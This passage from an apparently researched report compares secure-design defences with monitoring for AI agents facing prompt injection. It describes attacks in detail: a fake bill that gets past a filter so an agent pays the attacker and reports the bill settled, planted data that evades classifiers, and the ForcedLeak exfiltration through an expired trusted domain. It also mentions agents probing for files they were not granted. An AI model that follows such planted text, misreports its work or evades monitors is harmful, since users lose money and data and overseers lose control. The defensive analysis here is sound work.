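In one banking task, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a file. The fixed attack fills the bill with a message ordering the AI assistant to send money to the attacker. PIGuard deletes almost all of the message, and the attack fails.

AutoDojo's version of the attack looks like a bill. It lists a verification fee of 0.01, names the attacker's account as the payee and includes a notice that the payment destination has changed. None of the text reads like an instruction to an assistant, so PIGuard does not flag it. The agent pays the attacker and tells the user that the bill is settled.

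The attacker has adapted to the filter by turning a planted instruction into text that is very close to planted data. A stricter PIGuard would delete text that also appears in genuine bills. CaMeL's payment rule would block the fake bill, but Xiang and colleagues pointed out that it would block genuine bills too.

Ma and colleagues also tried giving the attacking model more information, including PIGuard's scores and the reason each attempt failed. Its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it concentrated on getting past the filter and produced text too mild to influence the agent. When a filter is in place, an attack must both get past it and influence the agent, which helps the defender a little.

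#### Vague requests are easier to hijack

The user's request also matters. Some tasks in the test specified the action and every detail, such as changing an address to one the user supplied. Others let outside text determine the action, for example by telling the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

With GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded on 46–54% of the open-ended cases against PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter, compared with 4–21% of the fully specified ones. It succeeded on only 8.3% of the open-ended cases against Progent and 4.2% against DRIFT. These two defences often stopped the attack because they had given the agent read-only access. There were only 24 open-ended cases, though, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDojo succeeded on five of them (20.8%) against Progent.

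#### What the rules cost

With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL blocked every attack but reduced utility by 40 percentage points. Across the five models tested, it let through at most 1.8% of attacks and reduced utility by 25 to 51 points, far more than the seven points in its developers' own test with o3. Progent reduced utility by 3.5 to 10.6 points.

Progent did much worse on AgentDyn, a second set of tasks involving software projects, shopping and everyday errands. Its utility was 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% for the undefended agents. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on these tasks because it needs extensive rules for each set of tasks, and it had completed none of these in an earlier study. ROPE preserved most of the GPT-4o-mini agent's utility, at 43.3%, and let through 2.9% of attacks. That is promising, but members of the team that ran these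 tests also developed ROPE.

### Rules under attacks aimed at them

The obvious target for an adaptive attacker in Progent is the language model that writes and updates its rules. Shi and colleagues attacked this model in the original Progent paper and reported success rates of roughly 0.5–4.2% with GPT-4o. Narisetty and colleagues tried the same idea using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules.

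Their injection presented the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, hoping that the rule-writing model would permit it. They ran the whole experiment three times and averaged the results:

| Tasks | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
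| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that presenting the action as routine also made the injection less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. AutoDojo's attacker had the same problem when it focused on PIGuard. A low attack success rate in these tests may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

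The office tasks also lower the averages. The small model didn't follow the injections in those tasks even without Progent, so the tasks don't test the defence. Without them, the averages are about 39% with no defence, 6% with Progent under the standard attack and 4% with Progent under the adaptive one.

This small experiment used one weak model, one hand-written attack template and eight user tasks of each kind. It has not been peer reviewed, and Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle as Progent. They acknowledge most of these limits. They also report that average utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% with Progent, and that the defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls.

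*Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports a more persistent attack on a different system. The agents use diffusion language models, which draft a whole passage and refine it over several steps instead of writing from left to right. At each step, the researchers' software, CoDA, rules out tools, recipients and other values that a policy forbids. The policy is fixed before the agent reads any outside text.

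The attacker had 100 attempts in each scenario. After each failure, a second model explained what had gone wrong, and the attacker used the explanation to write the next injection. With policies that people had checked and revised, no attack succeeded on any of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. With policies that current language models had written in a single attempt, attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and none in the other three groups. In three of the four groups, the same attacker also got past a language model prompted to act as a guardrail.

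This is close to a direct comparison between a fixed rule and a model's judgement. However, rewording an injection can't change the outcome once software enforces a rule exactly, so the zero mostly shows that the policies excluded everything the benchmark's attackers wanted. When policies don't, attacks can succeed, as the 10% on banking shows. Two other caveats are that diffusion models are still unusual in agents and that the researchers were testing their own system.

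### Planted data gets past nearly everything

The fake bill worked because it gave the agent false information instead of an order. To test this kind of attack, Choi and colleagues first gave six models structured records, such as emails and calendar entries, into which an attacker had inserted text resembling extra fields. The models returned the attacker's false value in 31.3–43.3% of cases with these records, and in 33.3–100% with simplified web pages.

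They then put GPT-5.2 to work as an agent on 96 AgentDojo tasks, with 935 planted instructions and 108 planted pieces of data. No more than 0.7% of the planted instructions succeeded under any defence. The undefended agent obeyed only 0.2% of them, so there was almost nothing left for a defence to stop. Planted data produced very different results:

| Defence | Success of planted data | What went wrong |
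|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 50.0% | It found no suspicious instructions |
| AlignmentCheck | 45.4% | The actions matched the user's request |
| IsolateGPT | 40.7% | The plan held, but false values entered it |
| Random field names | 28.7% | False items in a list still counted |
| CaMeL without rules | 25.0% | The quarantined model extracted false values |
| CaMeL with normal rules | 23.1% | A bug removed the "untrusted" tags |
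| Progent | 22.2% | The rules left some values open |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0.0% | |

Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier for incoming text, detected 326 of the 935 planted instructions but none of the 108 pieces of planted data. AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether an action fits the user's request, referred 14 of the 108 planted-data attacks to a person but gave the right reason for only one. A person reading the other 13 explanations would have looked for the problem in the wrong place.

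In these attacks, as with the false address for Bob, only a value is wrong, so a defence has to check that value or where it came from.

CaMeL is supposed to do exactly that, so its 23.1% with normal rules is surprising. Choi and colleagues traced it to a bug in the code. When the quarantined model extracted a value from untrusted text, the value lost its tag, so the outsider's address would have passed the final check. They reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The result is a poor measure of CaMeL's design, but it shows that a guarantee about a design may not hold for the code a company has installed.

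Strict mode also tracks the indirect influence of untrusted data, such as when that data determines which steps run. It stopped all 108 attacks, which is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 3%. The agent completed about 35 of the 96 tasks (36.5%) in this mode, compared with 83 (86.5%) when undefended. Few companies would accept that for a general office assistant, although strict mode might suit an agent that handles a narrow range of payments.

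Measures that preserved more utility gave partial protection. Progent kept utility at 81.4%, and adding an unpredictable suffix to each field name kept it at 83.3%. The suffix made it hard for an attacker to forge a particular field, but it didn't help when the agent had to process a whole list, for example by adding up transactions, because the agent included the false entry even though it lacked the suffix. In the tests without an agent, removing punctuation from untrusted text stopped most attacks on structured records, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths that the models needed.

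### How far models can resist by themselves

GPT-5.2's resistance to planted instructions comes from its training, and such resistance can matter more than the choice of defence. In Ma and colleagues' tests, AutoDojo succeeded 1.8% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, and 7.7% of the time against GPT-4o-mini protected by Progent.

A rate for a single attempt can be misleading, though, because an outsider can send the assistant as many emails as they like. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

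$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Decoder presents this as a general test of prompt injection, while VentureBeat says the same figures come from coding environments.

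If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would rise to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates rose more slowly, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, so repeated failures in a scenario meant later attempts there were also less likely to succeed. An attacker with 100 attempts still succeeded more than half the time against a model that had blocked 95% of single attempts.

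Results also vary with what the agent is doing. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With the safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

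The figures improved a good deal during 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these results from Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model:

| Model | Success at one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
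| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 20.8% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. Gray Swan devised the 15-attempt test, but Anthropic published the comparison and has an interest in the result. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is still large enough that a company choosing a model for an email assistant has reason to consider it.

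Even at a 2.0% rate, an attacker who made 15 attempts against each of 1,000 companies would expect to succeed at about 20 of them, if that rate carried over to real assistants. By contrast, a fixed rule that forbids emails to outside addresses blocks them however many times the attacker tries, although the attacker can use repeated attempts to look for something the rule doesn't cover.

An agent that resists planted instructions can still accept false data. The GPT-5.2 agent that obeyed 0.2% of planted instructions accepted 49.1% of planted data. The 15-attempt figures for Opus 5 come from a prompt-injection benchmark, so they may not apply to forged senders and altered addresses.

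### Which comparisons are fair?

Ma and colleagues provide the best comparison of rules with detectors, because they tested every defence on the same tasks and models against the same attacker. On AgentDojo, Progent let through fewer attacks and completed more tasks than PIGuard with all five models, so it is clearly the better choice of the two for similar work. On AgentDyn, where the tasks are more open-ended, Progent still let through fewer attacks, but PIGuard completed few tasks and Progent completed even fewer. Most people would not want to use the agent that either defence left them with there.

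The comparison covers only detectors that delete suspicious text before the agent reads it. It doesn't include detectors that review each tool call or examine a whole run, as some in the previous section do. Cardei and colleagues' guardrail is a second example of a model's judgement performing worse than a fixed rule, though the models tested were unusual.

Narisetty and colleagues contrast their 2.6% for Progent with Nasr and colleagues' 90% for detectors, but warn that the comparison is only qualitative. The 90% comes from experts with large resources, and the 2.6% from a single template against a small model. Opus 5's 2.0% also can't be reliably compared with CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, because the attacks, the number of attempts and the underlying models all differ.

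None of these studies tested CaMeL, FIDES or Progent against attackers who were as strong as Nasr and colleagues' and fully knew the defence's rules. Such attackers would probably spend little time on wording and instead look for data with the wrong label or harmful actions that the rules already permit. Narisetty and colleagues name the search for such permitted actions as their next experiment. Choi and colleagues fixed their 108 data injections in advance, so the attack success rates of 22.2% against Progent and even zero against strict mode are minimums for what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

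These studies also didn't compare the two approaches at an equal loss of legitimate tasks. Researchers could tighten a detector's threshold until it loses as many legitimate tasks as CaMeL does, then attack both systems with the same budget. They could repeat the test at the much smaller loss a company might tolerate, where CaMeL would need looser rules and the detector would miss more attacks.

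## Do the two approaches complement each other?

Secure design and behaviour monitoring complement each other, though less than talk of security layers usually implies. A monitor adds protection only against attacks that the design lets through, which are often the ones that look most like ordinary work. The two approaches also compete for money and staff time, and some designs stop a monitor from seeing what the agent does.

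### Should structure replace detection?

Narisetty and colleagues base their case for structural defences on the history of computer security, in which they say such defences prevailed over detection. Besides SQL injection, they consider buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into memory that controls the program, and cross-site scripting, in which a browser runs an attacker's text as part of a web page. Engineers dealt with these problems by changing how programs handled data, for example by making data memory non-executable or encoding text before a page displays it.

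An article from O'Reilly, a technical publisher, applies the same reasoning to agents' actions. Checking whether a payment exceeds a limit has a definite answer, whereas recognising a disguised instruction is an open-ended problem. In the article's example, a purchasing agent may approve invoices of up to $50,000 from registered vendors, but needs a person's approval for anything above $10,000. If injected text leads the agent to approve $1.2 million, ordinary code rejects the call before it reaches the payment system.

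That argument is strong for large payments to strangers, but it applies less well to a false $9,000 invoice from a registered vendor, which passes all of these checks. The article also accepts that some decisions, such as whether an email is phishing, can't be reduced to a rule, and recommends leaving those to a model while keeping the consequences reversible. Narisetty and colleagues, whose employer builds tools for deterministic enforcement, likewise accept that filters have some value as one layer among several. Neither source really argues for having no detection.

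### Assuming the model has already been deceived

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, Ross McKerchar of Sophos, which sells monitoring for computers and networks, starts from what a company can do within six months. Filters fail against adaptive attackers, and he found no mainstream harness that had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern. He therefore advises companies to assume that an attacker will deceive the model, and to limit the damage with controls outside the model. He compares this to the change about a decade ago, when security teams stopped trying to block every malicious program and began limiting what such a program could reach.

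His seven recommended measures include both approaches. Sandboxes, separate storage for credentials and tools with a fixed format count here as secure design. Endpoint detection and response (EDR), which watches the programs, files and connections on a computer, is monitoring. He wants outbound traffic to be both restricted and monitored, because "restriction alone misses novel paths, and monitoring alone detects too late". He therefore disagrees with Narisetty and colleagues less than it first appears.

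Shreyans Mehta makes a stronger claim for monitoring in SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Security Reaches a Turning Point*. He argues that input screening and identity checks both happen too early, and that the decisive control is monitoring whether each action fits the agent's job. He cites an internal test at Anthropic in which a prompt resembling ordinary task instructions led an agent to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. He also describes agents that made thousands of legitimate tool calls and then began probing for files nobody had given them access to. An injection filter could not have caught this behaviour, because no attacker was involved.

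The second example is less convincing than Mehta suggests. If nobody had granted access to the files, ordinary permissions should have blocked the attempts to reach them, and the monitor only detected those attempts. Mehta names no customer and gives no figures. He also co-founded Cequence Security, which sells a gateway that supervises agents. He says Anthropic, the security consultant Chase Cunningham and Cequence reached the same conclusion independently, but Cunningham also praises the gateway in a Cequence press release.

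Anthropic's experience supports secure design more than Mehta's account implies. *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes the sandboxes, virtual machines and limits on outbound traffic that Anthropic uses for its own agents. The company had found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. It put most of its engineering effort into limiting what the agent can do. Even CrowdStrike, best known for detection, recommends in *Secure Agent Harness Execution* that developers "contain by construction, not by trust".

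### Designing the rules and the judge together

Xiang and colleagues think fixed rules can't settle every security decision, so developers should design the rules and the judging model together. Their proposed judge sees only a structured description of each change to a plan, so developers can train and test it for one narrow task instead of against every possible attack in every kind of text.

If runtime monitoring and secure design are combined carelessly, the result can be only as strong as the detector. Xiang and colleagues describe AgentArmor, a system that tracks where data goes and blocks forbidden flows. A language model works out those flows by reading raw text from the agent's environment, so an attacker can write text aimed at that model. The attacker may then be able to change the information that the fixed blocking rule relies on.

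In Help Net Security's *Engineering trust*, a security lead for Fitbit's health coach describes a more conventional combination of the two approaches. The agent gets the minimum access it needs, and every action carries the identity of the user who requested it, so a deceived agent can do no more than that user could. A second model screens untrusted input, and automated attacks test all of these defences together. The article recommends a small screening model to limit delays, such as one from Protect AI. A classifier from that company let through 15.4% of AutoDojo's attacks on GPT-4o-mini, so the access limits would have to contain many attacks.

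### Which threats does each approach cover?

The next table compares the two approaches on the six attack routes described earlier. "Prevents" includes deterministic enforcement and applies only if the rules and labels are correct.

| Threat | What design prevents | What a monitor can detect | What can get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Actions outside the plan or rules | Crude instructions and unusual destinations | A permitted action that looks routine |
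| Data injection | Use of values from untrusted sources | Very little | False facts that the task has to rely on |
| Poisoned tools, packages and memory | Unapproved tool changes and strangers' writes to memory | Suspicious memory entries, or strange activity after an installation | A malicious package that seems to suit the task |
| Ordinary software flaws | Access from outside, and much of the damage after a break-in | Programs and connections that the server doesn't normally start | Theft through the server's normal connections |
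| Malicious or careless user | Access beyond the user's own | Repeated attempts from one account | Misuse of data the user may open; unapproved applications |
| Agent exceeding its authority | Any action the agent has no access to perform | Repeated attempts to reach forbidden files | A destructive mistake within its permissions |

The two approaches work together best against ordinary flaws. McKerchar points out that intruders can do only a limited set of things after a break-in, such as opening a command line or reading stored passwords. EDR can look for these actions whichever flaw let the intruder in. Secure design limits where the intruder can go next, while EDR alerts staff to the intrusion.

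The two approaches also combine fairly well against poisoned memory, because the attack has to persist. An instruction disappears when the session ends unless it reaches the agent's stored memory, which the agent loads in every session. The instruction can also spread if another agent reads the output. McKerchar advises treating each write to memory as a security event. Whenever text passes from one session or agent to another, the company can inspect it before it does harm.

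Both approaches are weaker against data injection. Checking where a value came from can stop the attack, but it also blocks legitimate tasks that use outside data. The classifier in Choi and colleagues' tests detected none of the planted data, so a monitor can't do much to make up for a missing label on a value.

Xiang and colleagues doubt that software alone can decide whether a package is malicious. A stranger giving troubleshooting advice may recommend a package that looks relevant to the task, and human programmers often install such packages without checking them. A company can decide in advance which packages to allow by keeping an approved list, but its agent then has to wait for someone to approve each new one.

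An agent's own mistakes can be just as hard to detect. In McKerchar's example, an agent with proper instructions deletes the wrong directory. EDR records an ordinary deletion command, with no sign that the directory was the wrong one. If the agent's job includes deleting files, a backup at least makes the loss reversible.

### How much does a second layer add?

Suppose an application's design lets 5% of attacks through and a monitor misses 20% of those. Then 1% of attacks succeed. The general formula is

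$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{passes design}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{passes design})$$

The monitor's miss rate may be much higher among attacks that have already passed the design than among all attacks, because the attacks that pass may be the ones that look normal. If 5% of attacks pass the design and the monitor misses 80% of those, adding the monitor reduces the share of attacks that succeed only from 5% to 4%.

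An ordinary test of a monitor may not show how well it catches the attacks that get past a secure design. Suppose the monitor misses 200 of 1,000 attacks, or 20%, and the design stops all but 50. If the monitor's misses are spread evenly, 10 of those 50 attacks succeed. But if 40 of the 200 misses fall among the 50, then 40 succeed, and an ordinary test could still show the same 20% miss rate. A buyer therefore needs to test the monitor on the attacks that get past the design.

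CrowdStrike describes seven layers that operate independently, which is sensible because a fault in one layer's code needn't disable the others. But this doesn't make their failures statistically independent, because one well-disguised request may look acceptable to several layers at once. Malicious text becomes harder to detect as it becomes more like ordinary business text, as with the fake bill that got past PIGuard.

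Sometimes a rule has the opposite effect and forces the attacker to do something conspicuous. Mehta recounts another case from Anthropic, in which an attacker planted a file containing an API key, the password a program uses to identify an account. The agent followed the file's instructions and uploaded data to an approved domain using the attacker's key. The rule checked only the destination, so it allowed the upload. Mehta concludes that approving a domain grants an agent every function available there.

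The unfamiliar key was still a sign of the attack. McKerchar suggests listing the secrets an agent may use, in scrambled form, and the services each may go to, then blocking anything else. Such a list would have stopped this upload. To save work, he also suggests assuming that the first use of any secret is legitimate. That assumption could have let the attacker's key through, because the agent had never used it before.

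### The Salesforce flaw

In 2025, Noma Labs found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, that no rule or monitor stopped. Noma Labs is part of Noma Security, which sells protection for agents. Nytro (2025) reposted the lab's report, *ForcedLeak*, in full on a security forum.

The attack began with a form on a company's website where potential customers, or leads, can submit their details. Most fields accepted 40 or 80 characters, but the description field accepted 42,000. Noma put its instructions there. An employee later asked the agent to look up a lead called "Alice Bob", answer that person's questions and draft an email with the results.

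The planted text contained questions about how many leads the company had, what colour red and yellow make, and what the leads' email addresses were. These were followed by an instruction to end the answer with an image whose web address contained those email addresses. Willison had found this trick, which leaks data through the browser, in many other products.

Salesforce's pages told the browser to load images only from listed domains, which should have blocked requests to an attacker's website. The browser enforced this rule correctly, but the list still included my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had expired. Noma bought the domain for $5 and received the data there.

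Willison recognised *ForcedLeak* as another case of his lethal trifecta. The agent also had more access than the request required. If code had limited the agent to the lead the employee named, the attacker would have got back only the details they had typed into the form.

O'Reilly's article claims that every security control classified the traffic as legitimate traffic to a trusted domain. A monitor that relied on the same list of trusted domains would have repeated the rule's mistake, so both layers would have failed together. A monitor using other evidence might have flagged HTML in a customer's enquiry, or a newly registered domain, as McKerchar recommends. Noma's report doesn't describe a detector that examined the attack and missed it, so the case is better evidence about stale rules than about detectors. Noma also says real-time detection and other runtime controls would have prevented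 the delayed attack, but it reports no test of this.

The Hacker News (2025) reports the flaw's severity as 9.4 out of 10. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July and published it on 25 September. By then Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. This fixes the rule by adding another list, and somebody has to keep checking that Salesforce still controls every domain on it.

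### How each approach affects the other

A narrow design makes normal behaviour easier to define. If the email assistant can only read notes, search one folder, look up a colleague and send internal mail, a detector has few patterns to learn, and an attempt to run a command stands out. If this reduced false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of honest runs, the illustrative detector described earlier would raise about 10 false alarms for each real one instead of 105. The benefit is smaller when the application keeps changing. In a later post, Sophos asks how to review an agent workflow that rewrites itself every week, and acknowledges that security teams mostly answer such questions with judgement.

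Rules can also give the monitor evidence of an attack. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to perfect an attack, so blocked tool calls can reveal it early. This works best when the rule rarely blocks legitimate requests. Under the FIDES checks, which prevent agents from completing many legitimate tasks, a blocked call would be a much weaker sign of an attack.

Monitoring can improve the design in return. McKerchar recommends running Cedar, a language for writing permission rules, in a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them. The log shows which tools an agent uses before the company starts blocking any. Staff can find a web-reading tool that nobody labelled as untrusted, or remove an assistant's permission to delete email if the assistant hasn't used that permission for three months. Checking the list of allowed domains would be a better way to find one that has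 expired, since traffic to it may look normal.

Monitoring can increase risk if a company treats it as a reason to give the agent wider access. If a monitor reduces successful attacks from 5% to 4%, extra access that raises the average damage per successful attack by more than 25% outweighs the gain. Anthropic says that by May 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It says safeguards and training have made failures less likely, and that its developers are more productive as a result. This shows how quickly permissions can grow when things seem to be going well, though not that monitoring caused the growth. O'Reilly's article calls the wider tendency the normalisation of deviance, in which each uneventful day makes the next risky connection feel safer.

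The two approaches also draw on the same budget. Staff have to update the list of permitted destinations for each new service and investigate alarms. McKerchar warns that decrypting traffic for inspection can be expensive and that network controls fail in ways that are hard to diagnose. Fixed rules for a few dangerous actions probably deserve funding first, because they keep working when nobody is reading the alerts.

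The two approaches sometimes conflict for technical reasons. Forkast reports that compliance teams have complained about sandboxes and virtual machines, because the boundary that contains the agent also prevents EDR on the host from monitoring activity inside it. McKerchar recommends running agents in remote environments for better isolation, but also says EDR is weakest where the company doesn't own the host. A company that moves its agents to remote environments may therefore lose part of the monitoring he recommends in the same article. It can recover some of that monitoring by logging tool calls at the boundary.

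### Can monitoring act in time?

Monitoring prevents harm only if detection and response finish before the irreversible step:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{irreversible}}$$

Suppose the email assistant reads the altered notes at time zero and makes a call every 14 seconds, roughly the pace of the sessions in the May database theft. It searches for the budget at 14 seconds, looks up an address at 28 and sends the email at 42. In the table, the detector is assumed to raise its alarm at the search.

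| Response | When it takes effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews the alert in 5 minutes | 314 seconds | The email left about four and a half minutes earlier |
| Software suspends the agent in 10 seconds | 24 seconds | The email never leaves |
| Code checks each call before it runs | Before the email leaves | The email waits for the verdict, however long that takes |
| The mail server holds the email for 10 minutes while a person reviews the alert | 314 seconds | The person can cancel the email |

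People reviewing alerts are far too slow to stop a fast attack. Docker's *The 3Cs* makes the same objection, that logs and warnings often come after the action has begun. Docker has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells containers, a form of isolation, but the timing problem exists regardless of its product. Human review is more useful against slower attacks, such as the gradual poisoning of an agent's memory.

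Automatic containment stops an attack only if the alarm comes early enough. If the detector first raises an alarm when the email is leaving, a 10-second response is too late. Abrams (2026), writing for Akamai, which sells network isolation, calls automated containment a basic requirement because automated attacks move quickly. The requirement is reasonable for dangerous actions, even though false alarms would interrupt legitimate work.

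A check before each action removes the race, because the action can't begin until the check finishes. The check can be a fixed rule or a detector. A detector used this way has enough time, but it makes the same mistakes as before and delays every call. A person can also do the checking, but McKerchar puts the wait for an approval at seconds to minutes, and Anthropic's 93% figure suggests that people would approve many actions without really checking them. McKerchar advises approving safe, frequent actions automatically and reserving people for rare, irreversible ones.

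Delaying the email combines the two approaches more effectively. Designers can often postpone an irreversible step, for example by moving deleted files to a recycle bin for a week. This gives slow monitoring, such as human review, time to work, but the delay is unacceptable for some tasks.

### Flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) claims that frontier models are cutting the time between a vulnerability and an exploit from months to hours. The exploitation records examined earlier only partly support attributing this change to AI. The question matters less for zero-days, because no patch is available yet, however quickly a company installs patches.

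Secure design can help even against flaws nobody has discovered. If a company keeps Marimo or Langflow on a private network, strangers can't reach the part of the software that lacks a login check. If an attacker gets in anyway, the damage depends on what the machine can reach. In the May intrusion, the Marimo machine held cloud keys that eventually led to the database. If a separate process had held those keys and allowed the notebook only the few requests it needed, the attacker would have had to find another route.

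Limits on outbound traffic can also break an attack partway through. The common attacks on Log4j, a widely used logging program, made the victim's server fetch code from a machine the attacker controlled, which a server blocked from contacting unknown machines couldn't do. These limits don't stop an intruder who only wants to delete files, and they would not have stopped the image in the Salesforce attack, because its destination was on the approved list.

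The protective software can also have unpatched flaws. Many sandboxes share the kernel, the central part of the operating system, with the computer they run on, so a kernel flaw can let code escape the sandbox. McKerchar cites a recent kernel flaw, Copy.Fail, as a reason to prefer a separate remote environment. If the agent runs there, an attacker who escapes the sandbox has still not reached the employee's computer.

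## How far has industry adopted each approach?

The large AI companies now ship both kinds of defence, often in the same product, but they differ in which ones they turn on by default. Sandboxes and models that review actions are on by default in some products, while systems that track where each piece of data came from are still experimental options.

### Claude Code reviews actions by default

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing those prompts with auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for individual and team subscribers. By November, Anthropic had extended the change to interactive sessions on every plan, in the terminal and in the code editor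 VS Code. Manual mode is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law and for scripts that run the agent unattended.

Auto mode is behaviour monitoring, because a model judges whether to allow a command. This is true even of what Anthropic calls "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside service. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve these, but it must first recognise a command as one. By contrast, the deny rules that a user or administrator writes are deterministic enforcement. They block in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks.

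Anthropic made the change because it found that users accepted 97% of permission prompts, though they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. The company then paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

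By the same counts, adding a human reviewer to auto mode's classifier would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked, or about 15%. The commands that auto mode missed were therefore also harder than average for people to spot.

The study probably understates somewhat how well people perform, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and their own files were never at risk. The study also doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. Gusto, a customer quoted in the announcement, reports a denial in about 10% of its sessions but doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones.

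Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its models against prompt injection, using 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. But even without safeguards, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or about two attacks in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier harder by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier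 missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

#### The sandbox is optional

Claude Code also has a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what shell commands can reach. This is secure design, and the limits apply regardless of the classifier's output. As of July 2026, a user had to switch the sandbox on or an administrator had to require it, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

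Once on, the sandbox lets commands write only to the project's folder and requires the user's approval before a command contacts a new website. It does not cover the agent's other tools. By default, commands can still read most files on the computer, including those where developers usually keep cloud passwords and login keys. A command that fails inside the sandbox can also run outside it if the user approves. Administrators can block these reads and reruns, but developers can still add to the list of programs that run without the sandbox.

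The two defences also fail differently in Claude Code. If Anthropic's server is supposed to review an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the command outside the sandbox. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would require a refusal in both cases, and administrators can change a setting so that Claude Code also refuses when the sandbox can't start.

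Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. That explains why a company might prefer to switch on a classifier for everyone, but a typical Claude Code user then depends on a model's judgement unless they have configured a sandbox themselves.

### Codex has the opposite defaults

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has the sandbox on and the reviewing model off by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the version that runs on a developer's computer can normally write only to the current project and has no network access. Unless the user changes the setting, it searches a stored web index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. The cloud version runs in a separate container and removes any configured passwords before the agent starts work.

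Codex requests the user's approval before doing anything outside these limits. The user can instead turn on Auto-review, which sends these requests to a reviewing model. Actions inside the sandbox go ahead without review, so the reviewing model has far fewer actions to judge than Claude Code's classifier has when no sandbox is running.

In one example from OpenAI, 720 Codex actions would have left the sandbox and interrupted the user. Auto-review examined them and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped for the user's input in the other three. The example shows how many interruptions Auto-review can prevent, but OpenAI doesn't establish how many of the remaining 713 actions were safe.

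Trajectory Labs' test included Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review. This drop is much larger than Claude's, but it can't all be attributed to the reviewer, because full access also removes the sandbox. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

OpenAI uses a stricter Codex configuration for its own staff than it gives its customers. It requires the sandbox, turns on Auto-review, allows connections to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Other companies can copy this configuration, but they would also need to turn on the export of activity logs, which is off by default, before their security staff could monitor the agent centrally.

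#### ChatGPT and the Atlas browser

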